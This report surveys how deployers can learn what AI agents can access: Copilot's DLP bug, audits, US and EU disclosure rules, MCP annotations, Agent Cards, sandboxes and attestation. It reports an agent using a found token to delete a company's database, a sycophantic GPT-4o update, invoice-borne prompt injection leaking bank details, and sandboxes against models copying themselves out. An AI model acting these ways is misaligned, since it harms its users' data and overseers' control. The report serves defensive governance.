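Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching a company's emails, documents and chats. The company can label an item "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing items with that label. In its March 2025 documentation for a preview of this feature, Microsoft promised that an item's content "won't be used in the response", although Copilot could still cite the item. Microsoft planned to extend the protection between June and September 2025 to cover emails, according to the copy of its notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025).

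In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite these policies. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January and Microsoft published an advisory on 3 February. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. It blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected.

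The failure lasted at least 20 days, from the first reports to the rollout of the fix, but it may have begun much earlier. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident record do not give the date the defect was introduced, the number of customers affected or the number of emails processed. If the defect had existed since Microsoft extended the policy to emails, customers lacked part of the protection for months.

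A Microsoft spokesperson told several outlets, including ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*), that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", because the user had written the emails. The confidentiality labels failed, but access permissions still worked. An employee could get a summary of their own confidential email, but the bug did not let a colleague read it.

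Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to accept because Copilot did not follow the settings in two folders, even though the settings themselves may have been intact. A law firm that had promised a client to keep certain correspondence away from AI tools would have broken that promise without knowing it. Permissions can also be too broad. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that security experts worry about how much employees already have permission to see.

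Testing would have caught the fault only if the tester had looked in the right folder. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, advises companies to test whether Copilot respects their labels in both emails and documents. The fault did not affect the inbox, so a tester who received a labelled email and asked Copilot about it would probably have seen the policy work, even though the sender could have got a summary of the same email.

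The Office 365 for IT Pros article describes a test in which Copilot found a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" but declined to reveal its contents. Microsoft's fix had already reached the author's organisation, so the test could not show whether the policy had worked in January. Microsoft's advisory listed the organisation as affected, but the author did not notice this until a reader left a comment. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), on the same site, describes a test of an early version of the policy on files. The author did not consider that a full test either, and the preview produced no audit records that could have confirmed the result.

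### What Microsoft's documentation covered

In an April 2026 version of its documentation, after the incident, Microsoft again stated that the content of a blocked item isn't "accessed by Copilot". It also listed limits on the policy's coverage:

- It covered only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025.
- It did not cover calendar invitations.
- It covered stored files only in SharePoint Online and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file services.
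- It did not scan files that a user uploaded with a prompt.

Another Microsoft guide from that month, on managing Copilot for security and compliance, listed more exceptions. Copilot did not recognise labels that protected Teams meetings and chats. If a company labelled a whole team or site "Confidential", the items inside did not inherit the label. DLP policies also could not stop Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, from summarising labelled files. Channel Agent checked the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel, so its answer could reveal a file's contents to people who were not allowed to open it. Microsoft warned the person asking that this could happen.

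Neither list mentions Sent Items or Drafts. A careful reader would have learned about several real gaps but still expected the policy to protect a labelled email after it was sent. The listed exceptions are better evidence than the provider's promise of protection, because a provider has little reason to invent gaps in its own product. However, a list of exceptions may still be incomplete.

The exceptions also change. In 2026, Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced that the policy would cover labelled files wherever they were stored, including on a user's own computer. A separate label setting was called "Prevent some connected experiences that analyze content", and administrators had to find out which experiences it covered. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026)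 reports that Microsoft announced in May that it would extend this setting to every such feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Both changes gave customers more protection, but a company that had recorded the old limits would have needed to revise its assessment.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Providers often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The company describes its own system and selects the controls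 it believes meet the criteria.

ISO certificates concern how an organisation manages risk. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the development and use of AI. An outside body checks that the organisation has a suitable management system and follows it.

| Assessment | Agent isolation | Credential scope | Instruction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Only if the company's description and controls include the agent's code environment | Access controls in general, but not necessarily the tokens that customers give to agents | No specific criterion |
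| ISO/IEC 27001 | Controls on separating networks, but no set test of an agent's sandbox | Rules for managing access, but no set test of each token | No specific control |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk management for AI systems, but no set test of a sandbox | No set test of tokens | No required order, though a company could document its own |

A provider can therefore hold all three while a deployer still doesn't know where its agent's code runs. Singh and colleagues write that an audit of an organisation "need not cover a particular product's untested behavior". An audit can also confirm that a control works as designed even if the design is flawed. Railway's account tokens permitted what Railway intended, so an auditor who checked whether Railway enforced its own access rules might have found nothing wrong before PocketOS lost its database.

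These assessments can still reveal things that a deployer's own tests cannot, because the auditor can see internal records and interview staff. A Type 2 report also covers months of operation, while a deployer's test may last only an afternoon. To benefit, a deployer has to read the full SOC 2 report, which companies usually share only under a confidentiality agreement, and check whether it covers the agent product, which suppliers it leaves out, and what failures the auditor found. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, and a deployer that skips one cannot rely on the auditor's conclusion.

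### Audits without inside access

The best-known case against relying on outside tests alone is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published in 2024, before AgentCore or ChatGPT Agent existed. In it, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors learn too little if they can only send a model requests and read its answers. Auditors with access to the model's internal workings can mount stronger attacks and study how it reaches an answer. If they also have the code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results, they can examine how the developer built the system and design better-targeted tests.

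Casper, Ezell and colleagues were writing mainly about models, but their argument about deployment details applies even more strongly to platforms. An auditor who could read the network rules for Amazon's sandbox would not have had to guess which type of traffic to try. Singh and colleagues point out that cloud services change over time, which makes old results hard to reproduce. They want testers to save enough information about each experiment for an independent reviewer to repeat it. On a rented platform, testers have to rely on the provider to save much of that information.

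Providers can reasonably object that an auditor with inside access could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. The 2024 paper discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a developer can accept such an arrangement. It is probably still unusual, since the AI Agent Index found no information about any third-party testing for most of its agents.

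Outside testers don't need the provider's permission, and the provider can't decide what they publish. BeyondTrust and Truffle Security both found serious problems by testing from outside. Inside access doesn't guarantee that anyone will look in the right place. Anthropic and Irregular could have inspected the connections in their test environment at any time, but they took months to discover that it was open to the internet. An auditor with both kinds of access could use the configuration to list the routes that should be closed, then try each one from inside the sandbox.

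## Disclosure rules in US procurement and EU guidance

An auditor can inspect a platform from the inside only if the provider agrees. Governments have more leverage, because they can make disclosure a condition of purchase, as the United States has done for AI models, or require it by law, as the European Union has done. But the US rules are about political bias, and the strictest EU rules are about large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. Neither government wrote its rules to tell deployers what an agent can access.

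### The US memorandum on "unbiased" AI

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is a nonpartisan tool, and its developer does not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

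The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December, explains how agencies must apply the order. They must write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts before extending them. A vendor that breaks the principles and refuses to correct this can lose the contract. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

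Every agency that buys a language model must request at least four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- model, system or data cards, which summarise training, known risks and test results;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

A vendor could supply all four and still reveal little about how an agent works. The office notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. Neumann and colleagues observe in *Prompt Governance* that model and system cards usually leave out system prompts.

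Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency may ask for further information in four areas:

- how the developer shaped the model, including its system prompts, the kinds of output its filters block, and any changes it made to satisfy foreign regulations;
- results of bias tests and other evaluations;
- controls for the customer, such as instructions that an agency can add to the developer's own system prompt;
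- system prompts, filters or extra training that a vendor has added to a model it did not develop.

The office mentions system prompts in every area except evaluations. An agency can read the instructions a vendor gives its model, but the office does not direct the agency to check whether the model follows them. Neumann and colleagues infer that the office assumed reading the prompt would be enough.

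Any extra request should also bear directly on the two principles. Whether a prompt favours one political party is clearly relevant to them, but where an agent's code runs is not. Agencies have separate security rules that may cover where code runs, such as those of FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud services.

Agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of a software company's larger product. The office warns that what an agency can find out then depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". Suppose an agency rents an agent from a reseller that built it on OpenAI's API. The reseller can share the instructions it wrote, but it may know no more than any other customer about the message OpenAI adds above them. The office tells agencies to take this problem into account but doesn't say what to do if the developer refuses to help. An agency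 could decline to buy, but that works only if another vendor discloses more.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to the department's contracting officers, turns memorandum M-26-04 into a clause for them to put in contracts. The clause goes further than the memorandum in several ways.

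The contractor must maintain its documentation, including known risks and "relevant security controls", for the whole contract. It must also give written notice before making material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation, if the changes are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the outputs. When a vendor adds AI features, M-26-04 requires agencies only to consider asking for updated disclosures.

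If the department asks, the contractor must describe the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour and explain how it has modified another company's model. It may be able to describe the prompts in its own words, because the clause requires "information sufficient to describe" them and does not mention their full text. The contractor must also let the department manage access and roles, and log and audit how people use the system. If the contractor fails to correct a breach, the department can withhold payment or stop using particular functions.

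The clause applies to subcontractors at every level, so a developer that is a subcontractor has to accept the same duties. This partly addresses the reseller problem, but it is unclear from the letter whether a developer counts as a subcontractor when a reseller only buys standard access to its API.

The department also limited the clause to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. Common commercial products such as Word and Excel, where AI is a minor element, may be exempt. Until the department issues further guidance, the clause does not apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

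### The model specification in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT models, can power many products. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to help providers of these models comply with the Act, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

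The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, while others must show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

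The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about five to 15 companies would fall under it. Before releasing such a model, a company has to give the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, a report on the model's risks and the company's measures against them. The report must contain a model specification, which covers:

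- the principles that the company wants the model to follow;
- how the model should rank different principles and instructions;
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions;
- the system prompt.

The second item is the order in which the model should prioritize instructions. The fourth, the system prompt, is ambiguous because one model can run with a different prompt in each product. Chan, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that a company must supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model, including its API. Chan gives the example of Grok 4, whose chat version had an instruction about political neutrality that the API version lacked. A regulator who saw only one prompt would misjudge the other product. The company would not have to supply prompts that its customers write, since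 it can't know them before release.

Chan also thinks that a specification need not settle every conflict. More than 800 pairs of principles in OpenAI's Model Spec could conflict, so Chan reads the Code as requiring a specification to settle only those conflicts that could significantly affect large-scale risks. One such conflict is between a user's instructions and a prompt injection. This is one researcher's interpretation, and the Code's wording allows others.

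The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Internal and external model evaluators receive the specification and system prompt as appropriate for their work. Deployers have no special right to any of these documents. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

Developers have official access only to what companies choose to publish. According to Chan, in March 2026 xAI published system prompts for Grok 4's API, its chat assistant and its assistant on X. Anthropic published them for its web and mobile apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published none. If Chan's reading of the Code is right, the AI Office should receive the text that OpenAI adds to API requests, while the developers whose software it affects rely on leaked copies.

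Neumann and colleagues criticise the Code for not requiring change logs or version numbers for prompts. This is slightly too harsh, because the Code requires both for the report that contains the prompt. But editing a prompt does not by itself require the company to update the report. The company must update the report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, and in most cases at least every six months for its most capable models.

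Prompts can change faster than that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic had updated its published prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 three times each by November 2025, about six months after the models' release.

### What the AI Act gives companies downstream

Article 53 of the Act brings some deployers closer to a right to information. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The wholesaler probably counts as a downstream provider if it builds its invoice agent on a model's API. If it rents a finished agent, the documentation goes to the company that built the agent, and Article 53 does not require that company to pass it on.

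The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, another part of the Code, explains how a provider can comply. The accompanying template, the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Downstream providers receive the model's release date, the types and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, its intended uses, the broad origins of its training data and the kinds of system it suits. They also receive a general description of the infrastructure and tools needed to integrate the model, for which the form recommends 100 words. None of the items covers sandboxing, credentials, the system prompt or instruction order.

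Downstream providers can request more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Companies that sign this chapter commit to answering within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, though they can protect trade secrets. The wholesaler could reasonably ask how the model ranks the wholesaler's instructions against the provider's, because this affects how the agent handles payments. It would have a weaker case for asking about the code sandbox, which is part of the provider's platform, not the model.

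These companies must also keep their documentation current and keep old versions for ten years. Downstream providers are entitled to the latest version, but the chapter does not expressly require anyone to tell them when the documentation changes.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission can now demand access to leading models, but it has limited capacity to check what companies submit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who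 led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

The Act gives providers stronger duties towards deployers when an AI system is high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July to delay them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. An agent that only adds up invoices would probably not be high-risk.

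### Sandboxes, credentials and instructions under these rules

| Rules | Sandboxing | Credential scope | Instruction order | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | No item | No item | System prompts, if the agency asks | Agencies consider requiring updates |
| Energy Department clause | "Relevant security controls", with no mention of sandboxes | Tools for managing access and roles | A description of system prompts, on request | Written notice before certain material changes |
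| EU Code, safety chapter | Sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself | No item on customers' credentials | Ranking and system prompt, for the AI Office and evaluators | Updated reports, for the AI Office |
| EU Code, transparency chapter | No item | No item | No item, but downstream providers can ask | Updated documents, with no express duty to alert customers |

The safety chapter mentions sandboxes among the defences against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Such a sandbox protects the developer's model, but even if it works well, a customer's invoices could still leak from a different environment.

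The Energy Department's clause requires contractors to document known risks, so it might have revealed the gap in Amazon's AgentCore sandbox once AWS had confirmed it. The clause less clearly covers the rollback of the first fix, because its list of changes that require notice does not include network settings. The department would have had to argue that the rollback changed a "safety policy".

Rules for AI companies can do little to reveal what many of an agent's credentials permit, because other companies issue them. The token that PocketOS's agent used came from Railway, a hosting company, and none of these rules would have required Railway to explain what its tokens permitted. An agent can also use credentials for banks, databases and delivery firms, each of which sets its own scopes.

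Companies also can't give advance notice of accidental changes, such as the return of Grok's old instructions. A duty to report failures afterwards can help, but the report may not reach deployers. The EU Code, for example, requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities within five days of learning that their model was involved.

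### Conflicting research on what system prompts achieve

These rules require more disclosure about instruction order than about the other two subjects, chiefly through system prompts. Whether that helps depends on how well system prompts control a model. Neumann and colleagues searched for research from 2022 to 2025, narrowed 923 records to 287 papers and extracted each paper's claims about system-level instructions. They grouped the claims under eight goals and noted whether each paper described the instructions as helping or hindering the goal.

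| Goal | Some papers report | Others report |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and fair behaviour | Explicit values can reduce unsafe outputs | Prompts can add or amplify bias, and some models stay unsafe despite clear instructions |
| Adapting to a role | Assigning a persona is a core use of system prompts | The effect of a persona "might largely be random" |
| Performance | Well-designed prompts improve accuracy | System prompts have no measurable effect |
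| Consistency | Explicit priorities keep behaviour steady | Models lose track of instructions in long conversations |
| Writing the prompt | Specific, detailed prompts work best | Shorter prompts work better |

These results may all be correct, since the papers tested different models, tasks and wording. But a prompt that works in one product may fail in another, which is a problem for a regulator. The review collects claims without combining measurements, so it cannot show how often system prompts work. It also excludes models that handle images, and its search ended in 2025, before the current models were released.

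Neumann and colleagues warn that governing AI through prompts can create a "false sense of control". Regulators may assume that they can use a company's instructions to infer its intentions and predict what its model will do, but the research does not reliably support either assumption. A vendor could meet the disclosure requirement by giving an agency a carefully worded prompt about neutrality, even if its model still gave slanted answers. The wholesaler could make the same mistake by treating "never change bank details" in an agent's prompt as a limit on what the agent can do.

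Neumann and colleagues do not expect more capable models to solve the problem by themselves. One company's prompt is only one layer of a model's instructions, so reading it reveals only part of what the model was told. The researchers want companies to document each version of their prompts, test how the layers interact and meet clear thresholds before release.

They found only eight policy documents that explicitly address system-level instructions, and some come closer to this advice than the US memorandum does. A draft guide from Singapore proposes testing how system prompts affect behaviour such as revealing data. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* encourages public bodies to document system prompts and make sure operators understand how a system behaves in different situations.

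### The case for disclosure

Neumann and colleagues regard disclosure as a starting point for evaluation. Chan explains that evaluators need one because a statement of what a company intends gives them something to compare the model's behaviour with. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after noticing that it flattered users, contrary to what the company intended.

An auditor can also look for differences between a published prompt and the one in use. Chan suggests that the AI Office compare the prompts it receives with those that outsiders have extracted, while allowing for errors in the extracted copies. It could also ask companies how they prevent unauthorised changes.

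Some parts of a prompt are useful to buyers even if the model doesn't reliably follow instructions. A developer who knew that GPT-5 received the date in UTC could have planned for customers in other time zones. The X users who read Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources had good reason to object even without measuring how often Grok followed it.

The warning about false control also applies much less to sandboxes and credentials than to prompts, because sandboxes and credentials limit an agent even when the model disobeys its instructions. A deployer could therefore predict what an agent can reach far better from an accurate description of the platform's network rules than from a system prompt. So far, the US and EU rules call for much more detail about prompts than about these technical limits.

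## Technical formats for declaring what agents and tools can do

Governments have asked providers for little detail about technical limits, but software developers have their own formats for describing tools and agents. The main ones are the Model Context Protocol's tool annotations and the Agent2Agent protocol's Agent Card. Both are machine-readable, so an agent's application can act on them without a person having to read documentation.

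### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools such as a database search or a payment service. A server offers the tools, and the application that runs the model (the client) calls them. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 20 support MCP. When MCP's maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, they reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

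Since March 2025, servers have been able to annotate each tool with a display title and four true-or-false values.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | What a client should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | It can change things |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | They may |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Repeating it may have an effect |
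| openWorldHint | It may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | It may |

The second and third annotations matter only if the tool isn't read-only, so the four together can distinguish at most ten kinds of tool. A tool that deletes one draft email and a tool that deletes a company's database could have identical labels.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent looks up suppliers' addresses with a tool called find_supplier, which an outside data company runs and has marked read-only.

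1. The client asks the server for its tools. It receives the tool's name, description and expected inputs, with readOnlyHint set to true.
2. If the wholesaler trusts the data company, the client may let the agent use the tool without asking a clerk. If not, the client should ignore the label and ask.
3. The model sends a supplier's name, and the server returns an address.

The label does not stop the server from changing or deleting a record at the third step. Model Context Protocol's specification *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". According to the protocol's official Python development kit, even a tool's descriptive title may not match what the tool does.

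Even an accurate "read-only" label would leave a risk, because it describes what a tool changes, not what its operator learns. If hidden text in an invoice led the agent to include bank details in its search, the data company would receive them. The company left out openWorldHint, so the client should assume that the tool deals with outsiders.

The designers of the Model Context Protocol argued from the start about how clients should treat annotations they can't trust. In a March 2026 blog post, the protocol's maintainers recall that its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use an annotation "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

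By March, developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, none of which had moved past the draft stage. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them together after finding gaps in their own use of MCP. Several would help a client notice when a session contains all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A client can't detect this from any single tool's label, since users often combine tools from several servers. The July version kept the same four hints. The charter of MCP's interest group on annotations lists six proposals. The group will also consider runtime annotations, which software would evaluate during use instead of reading a fixed value from the tool's definition.

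### Agent Cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different developers find each other and work together. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls these agents "potentially opaque", meaning they can cooperate without access to each other's internal workings. Each agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard location on its website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the card's required and optional fields.

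Suppose the wholesaler's agent needs to book a delivery with a haulage firm's agent. The firm's card could cover the following:

| Subject | Fields | What the wholesaler's agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, description and version, with the provider optional | Which agent this is and perhaps who runs it |
| Skills | An identifier, name, description and tags for each skill | That it can quote prices and book collections |
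| Connection | Addresses, protocol versions, optional features, and input and output formats | How to send it a request |
| Authentication | Security schemes (optional) | What a caller must present to be let in |
| Signature | Cryptographic signatures (optional) | Whether anyone has altered the card since it was signed |

The skills listed on an agent's card don't limit what it can do. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, calls them "largely a descriptive concept" for what an agent "is likely to succeed at". The haulage firm's agent might be able to cancel bookings or issue refunds even if its card mentions neither.

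A deployer could easily misread the authentication fields as limits on what the agent can do. Tyk's *A2A protocol*, a guide from a company that sells API management software, includes a sample card with separate scopes for reading flight schedules and booking flights. These scopes are permissions that a caller needs. The card would look the same even if the flight agent's own credential let it delete every booking in the airline's database.

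Agent Cards have no standard field for the agent's isolation, the scope of its own credentials or its instruction order. Storyteq, a software company that uses Agent Cards, tells developers not to expect fields for "tools, permissions, or model selection", because it controls access to tools separately. An operator could put such facts in the free-text description or link to a manual, but other companies' software would not be programmed to look for them there.

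A signature protects the card from tampering but does not make its contents true. If AWS had put its original promise of "complete isolation" in a signed card, the signature would have been valid even though the promise was wrong.

These omissions make sense for a protocol that strangers use to do business, since the haulage firm has no reason to show every caller how its systems work. They matter more to a wholesaler that is about to send its customers' addresses to the firm's agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that MCP and A2A also can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent, although they can establish that it exists and has technical authorisation.

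### Showing a sandbox's health

Labels and cards describe a tool or agent in advance. Feng, Kim and colleagues proposed that an agent's interface should also show the current condition of its sandbox. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (December 2025), their paper, examined 22 agent systems for interface features that regulators could require.

Many systems that give an agent low-level control of a computer, such as access to a terminal, already show the user that it is working in a sandbox. The researchers want them to show the sandbox's "health" as well, which could include its age and any evidence that activity has leaked out. They recommend that regulators start with this display because developers have little commercial reason to add it, whereas many already show an agent's reasoning voluntarily.

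Feng and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which measurements would work best, or how to test a sandbox's strength without risking the harm it is meant to prevent. They also warn that poor measurements could make a broken sandbox look secure. Amazon's AgentCore sandbox shows how this might happen. New sessions had the same gap as old ones, so checking a sandbox's age would not have exposed it, and a leak detector that watched only ordinary web traffic would have found no leak. Age could still help identify sandboxes that may hold files or credentials from earlier tasks, since these build up in long-running sandboxes.

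The user would also have to trust the platform that produces the display. Feng and colleagues suggest having government AI institutes and independent evaluators such as METR check whether required features exist and behave as expected. This might have helped with Anthropic's test environment, where both operators believed that the models had no internet access. A display based on that belief would have shown the sandbox working properly, but an evaluator checking the display would have had a reason to test whether the models could reach the internet.

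### NIST's work on agent standards

In January 2026, NIST requested information on agent security, including ways to "constrain and monitor the extent of agent access" (NIST, 2026). On 17 February, it launched a wider programme with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which promised guidelines and other publications "in the months ahead". The programme supports industry-led standards, openly developed protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary and says NIST's security evaluations should help consumers compare products.

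*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked organisations what metadata an agent's identity needs and how much support they were seeing for MCP.

NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, draws on the replies. It criticises several practices that also appear in the public cases, including long-lived keys with broad access and credentials left in readable files. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived, tightly scoped tokens. It notes that existing standards can also tie a token to a secret key that only the legitimate holder has, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

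NIST has finished some related work. On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, which apply to online services generally. In October, it joined CISA and the NSA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), these are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, so most deployers are not the intended readers.

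The identity project was still at an early stage that month. Its next publication, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October as the second post in a blog series. NIST also plans formal publications. For now, a deployer can take useful advice from this work but cannot ask a platform for a declaration in a NIST format.

### Signed evidence of how an agent ran

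A platform could also supply evidence that its customers can check. 1Password, a company that makes password and access software, describes attestation as the use of "verifiable evidence about a workload" to establish trust. A workload is a running program, such as the sandbox that executes an agent's code. With suitable hardware, attestation can work like this:

1. The customer sends the platform a random number, so that the platform cannot reuse an old answer.
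2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key held in the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.

If both match, the customer knows which software the hardware loaded without relying on the platform's word. But the customer still has to trust the chip maker and whoever approved that version. The evidence also covers only what the hardware measured. If the network rules are part of a separate system, a match doesn't show where the code can send data. A signed fingerprint of AgentCore's sandbox software would not have revealed the gap unless somebody had already found it in that version or in the network around it.

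None of the four large vendors that Ansari examined offered such evidence through the interface customers use to run models. Standards for agents are at an early stage. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft addresses which agent performed an action, whether it was authorised and whether others can independently verify the evidence. It separates identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust into five layers, because current systems often mix them together. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one has not become a standard.

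Nvidia announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that it combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. According to Blycha and colleagues, the platform confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. These controls restrict what the agent does, but a customer of a platform built on them would also need signed records to confirm that the operator had turned them on.

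These formats and projects differ greatly in how ready they are:

| Format or project | Status |
|---|---|
| MCP's four tool annotations | Published specification, current version July 2026 |
| Further MCP annotations | Proposals under discussion |
| A2A's Agent Card | Published specification, now in version 1 |
| Sandbox health display | Research proposal |
| NIST's agent identity guidance | Concept paper and blog posts, with formal publications planned |
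| Sharif's framework for agent identity and evidence | Internet draft |
| Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform | Vendor announcement |

### Labels, enforced limits and checkable evidence

A deployer can learn from a label, a technical limit or signed evidence that a tool only reads data. For example, the wholesaler might want to confirm that its agent's search tool cannot change the accounts database.

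| Kind of statement | Example | Whom the wholesaler has to trust | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label the provider writes | The tool's developer marks it read-only | The developer | The tool changes records anyway |
| A limit the system enforces | The database gives the tool a credential that permits only reading | Whoever runs the database and set the permissions | The tool has another credential or route |
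| Evidence another party can check | Signed proof that the tool is running a version an auditor examined | The hardware maker and the auditor | The auditor missed a fault, or the proof leaves out part of the system |

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a proposed label is useful only when it is true, they want developers to build it into permissions or the software that runs the agent. They advise using network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

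Labels are still useful because they take little effort to add and software can act on them immediately. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) argues that without them, a tool that lists contacts and one that deletes them appear equally risky, so a company has to approve every call by hand or block all changes. StackOne sells connections between agents and business software, so it has an interest in promoting the feature, but the argument is sound. With labels, the wholesaler could let its agent look up suppliers freely and have it ask a clerk only before deleting one.

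MCP's defaults are cautious, so a missing label is fairly safe if the client follows them. A client that doesn't trust a server can ignore its labels and treat all its tools as potentially destructive. Labels that make a tool look safer than it is are the most dangerous, because a false "read-only" label may lead the client to skip a confirmation step, while a false "destructive" label only adds one.

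One objection to labels is that nobody verifies them. In gyorgy's *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, a developer complains that many people mistake annotations for a permission system, when an annotation is only something "the server author typed into a tool definition". Agents can also bypass a labelled tool. If PocketOS's agent had been given a Railway tool marked destructive, it could still have used the token it found to send the deletion request directly.

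In March, the maintainers reported that many servers had no annotations and that clients varied in how strictly they applied the defaults. No client showed people the annotations when asking for approval. About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP tools had turned on read-only mode, the closest thing the maintainers found to filtering tools by annotation.

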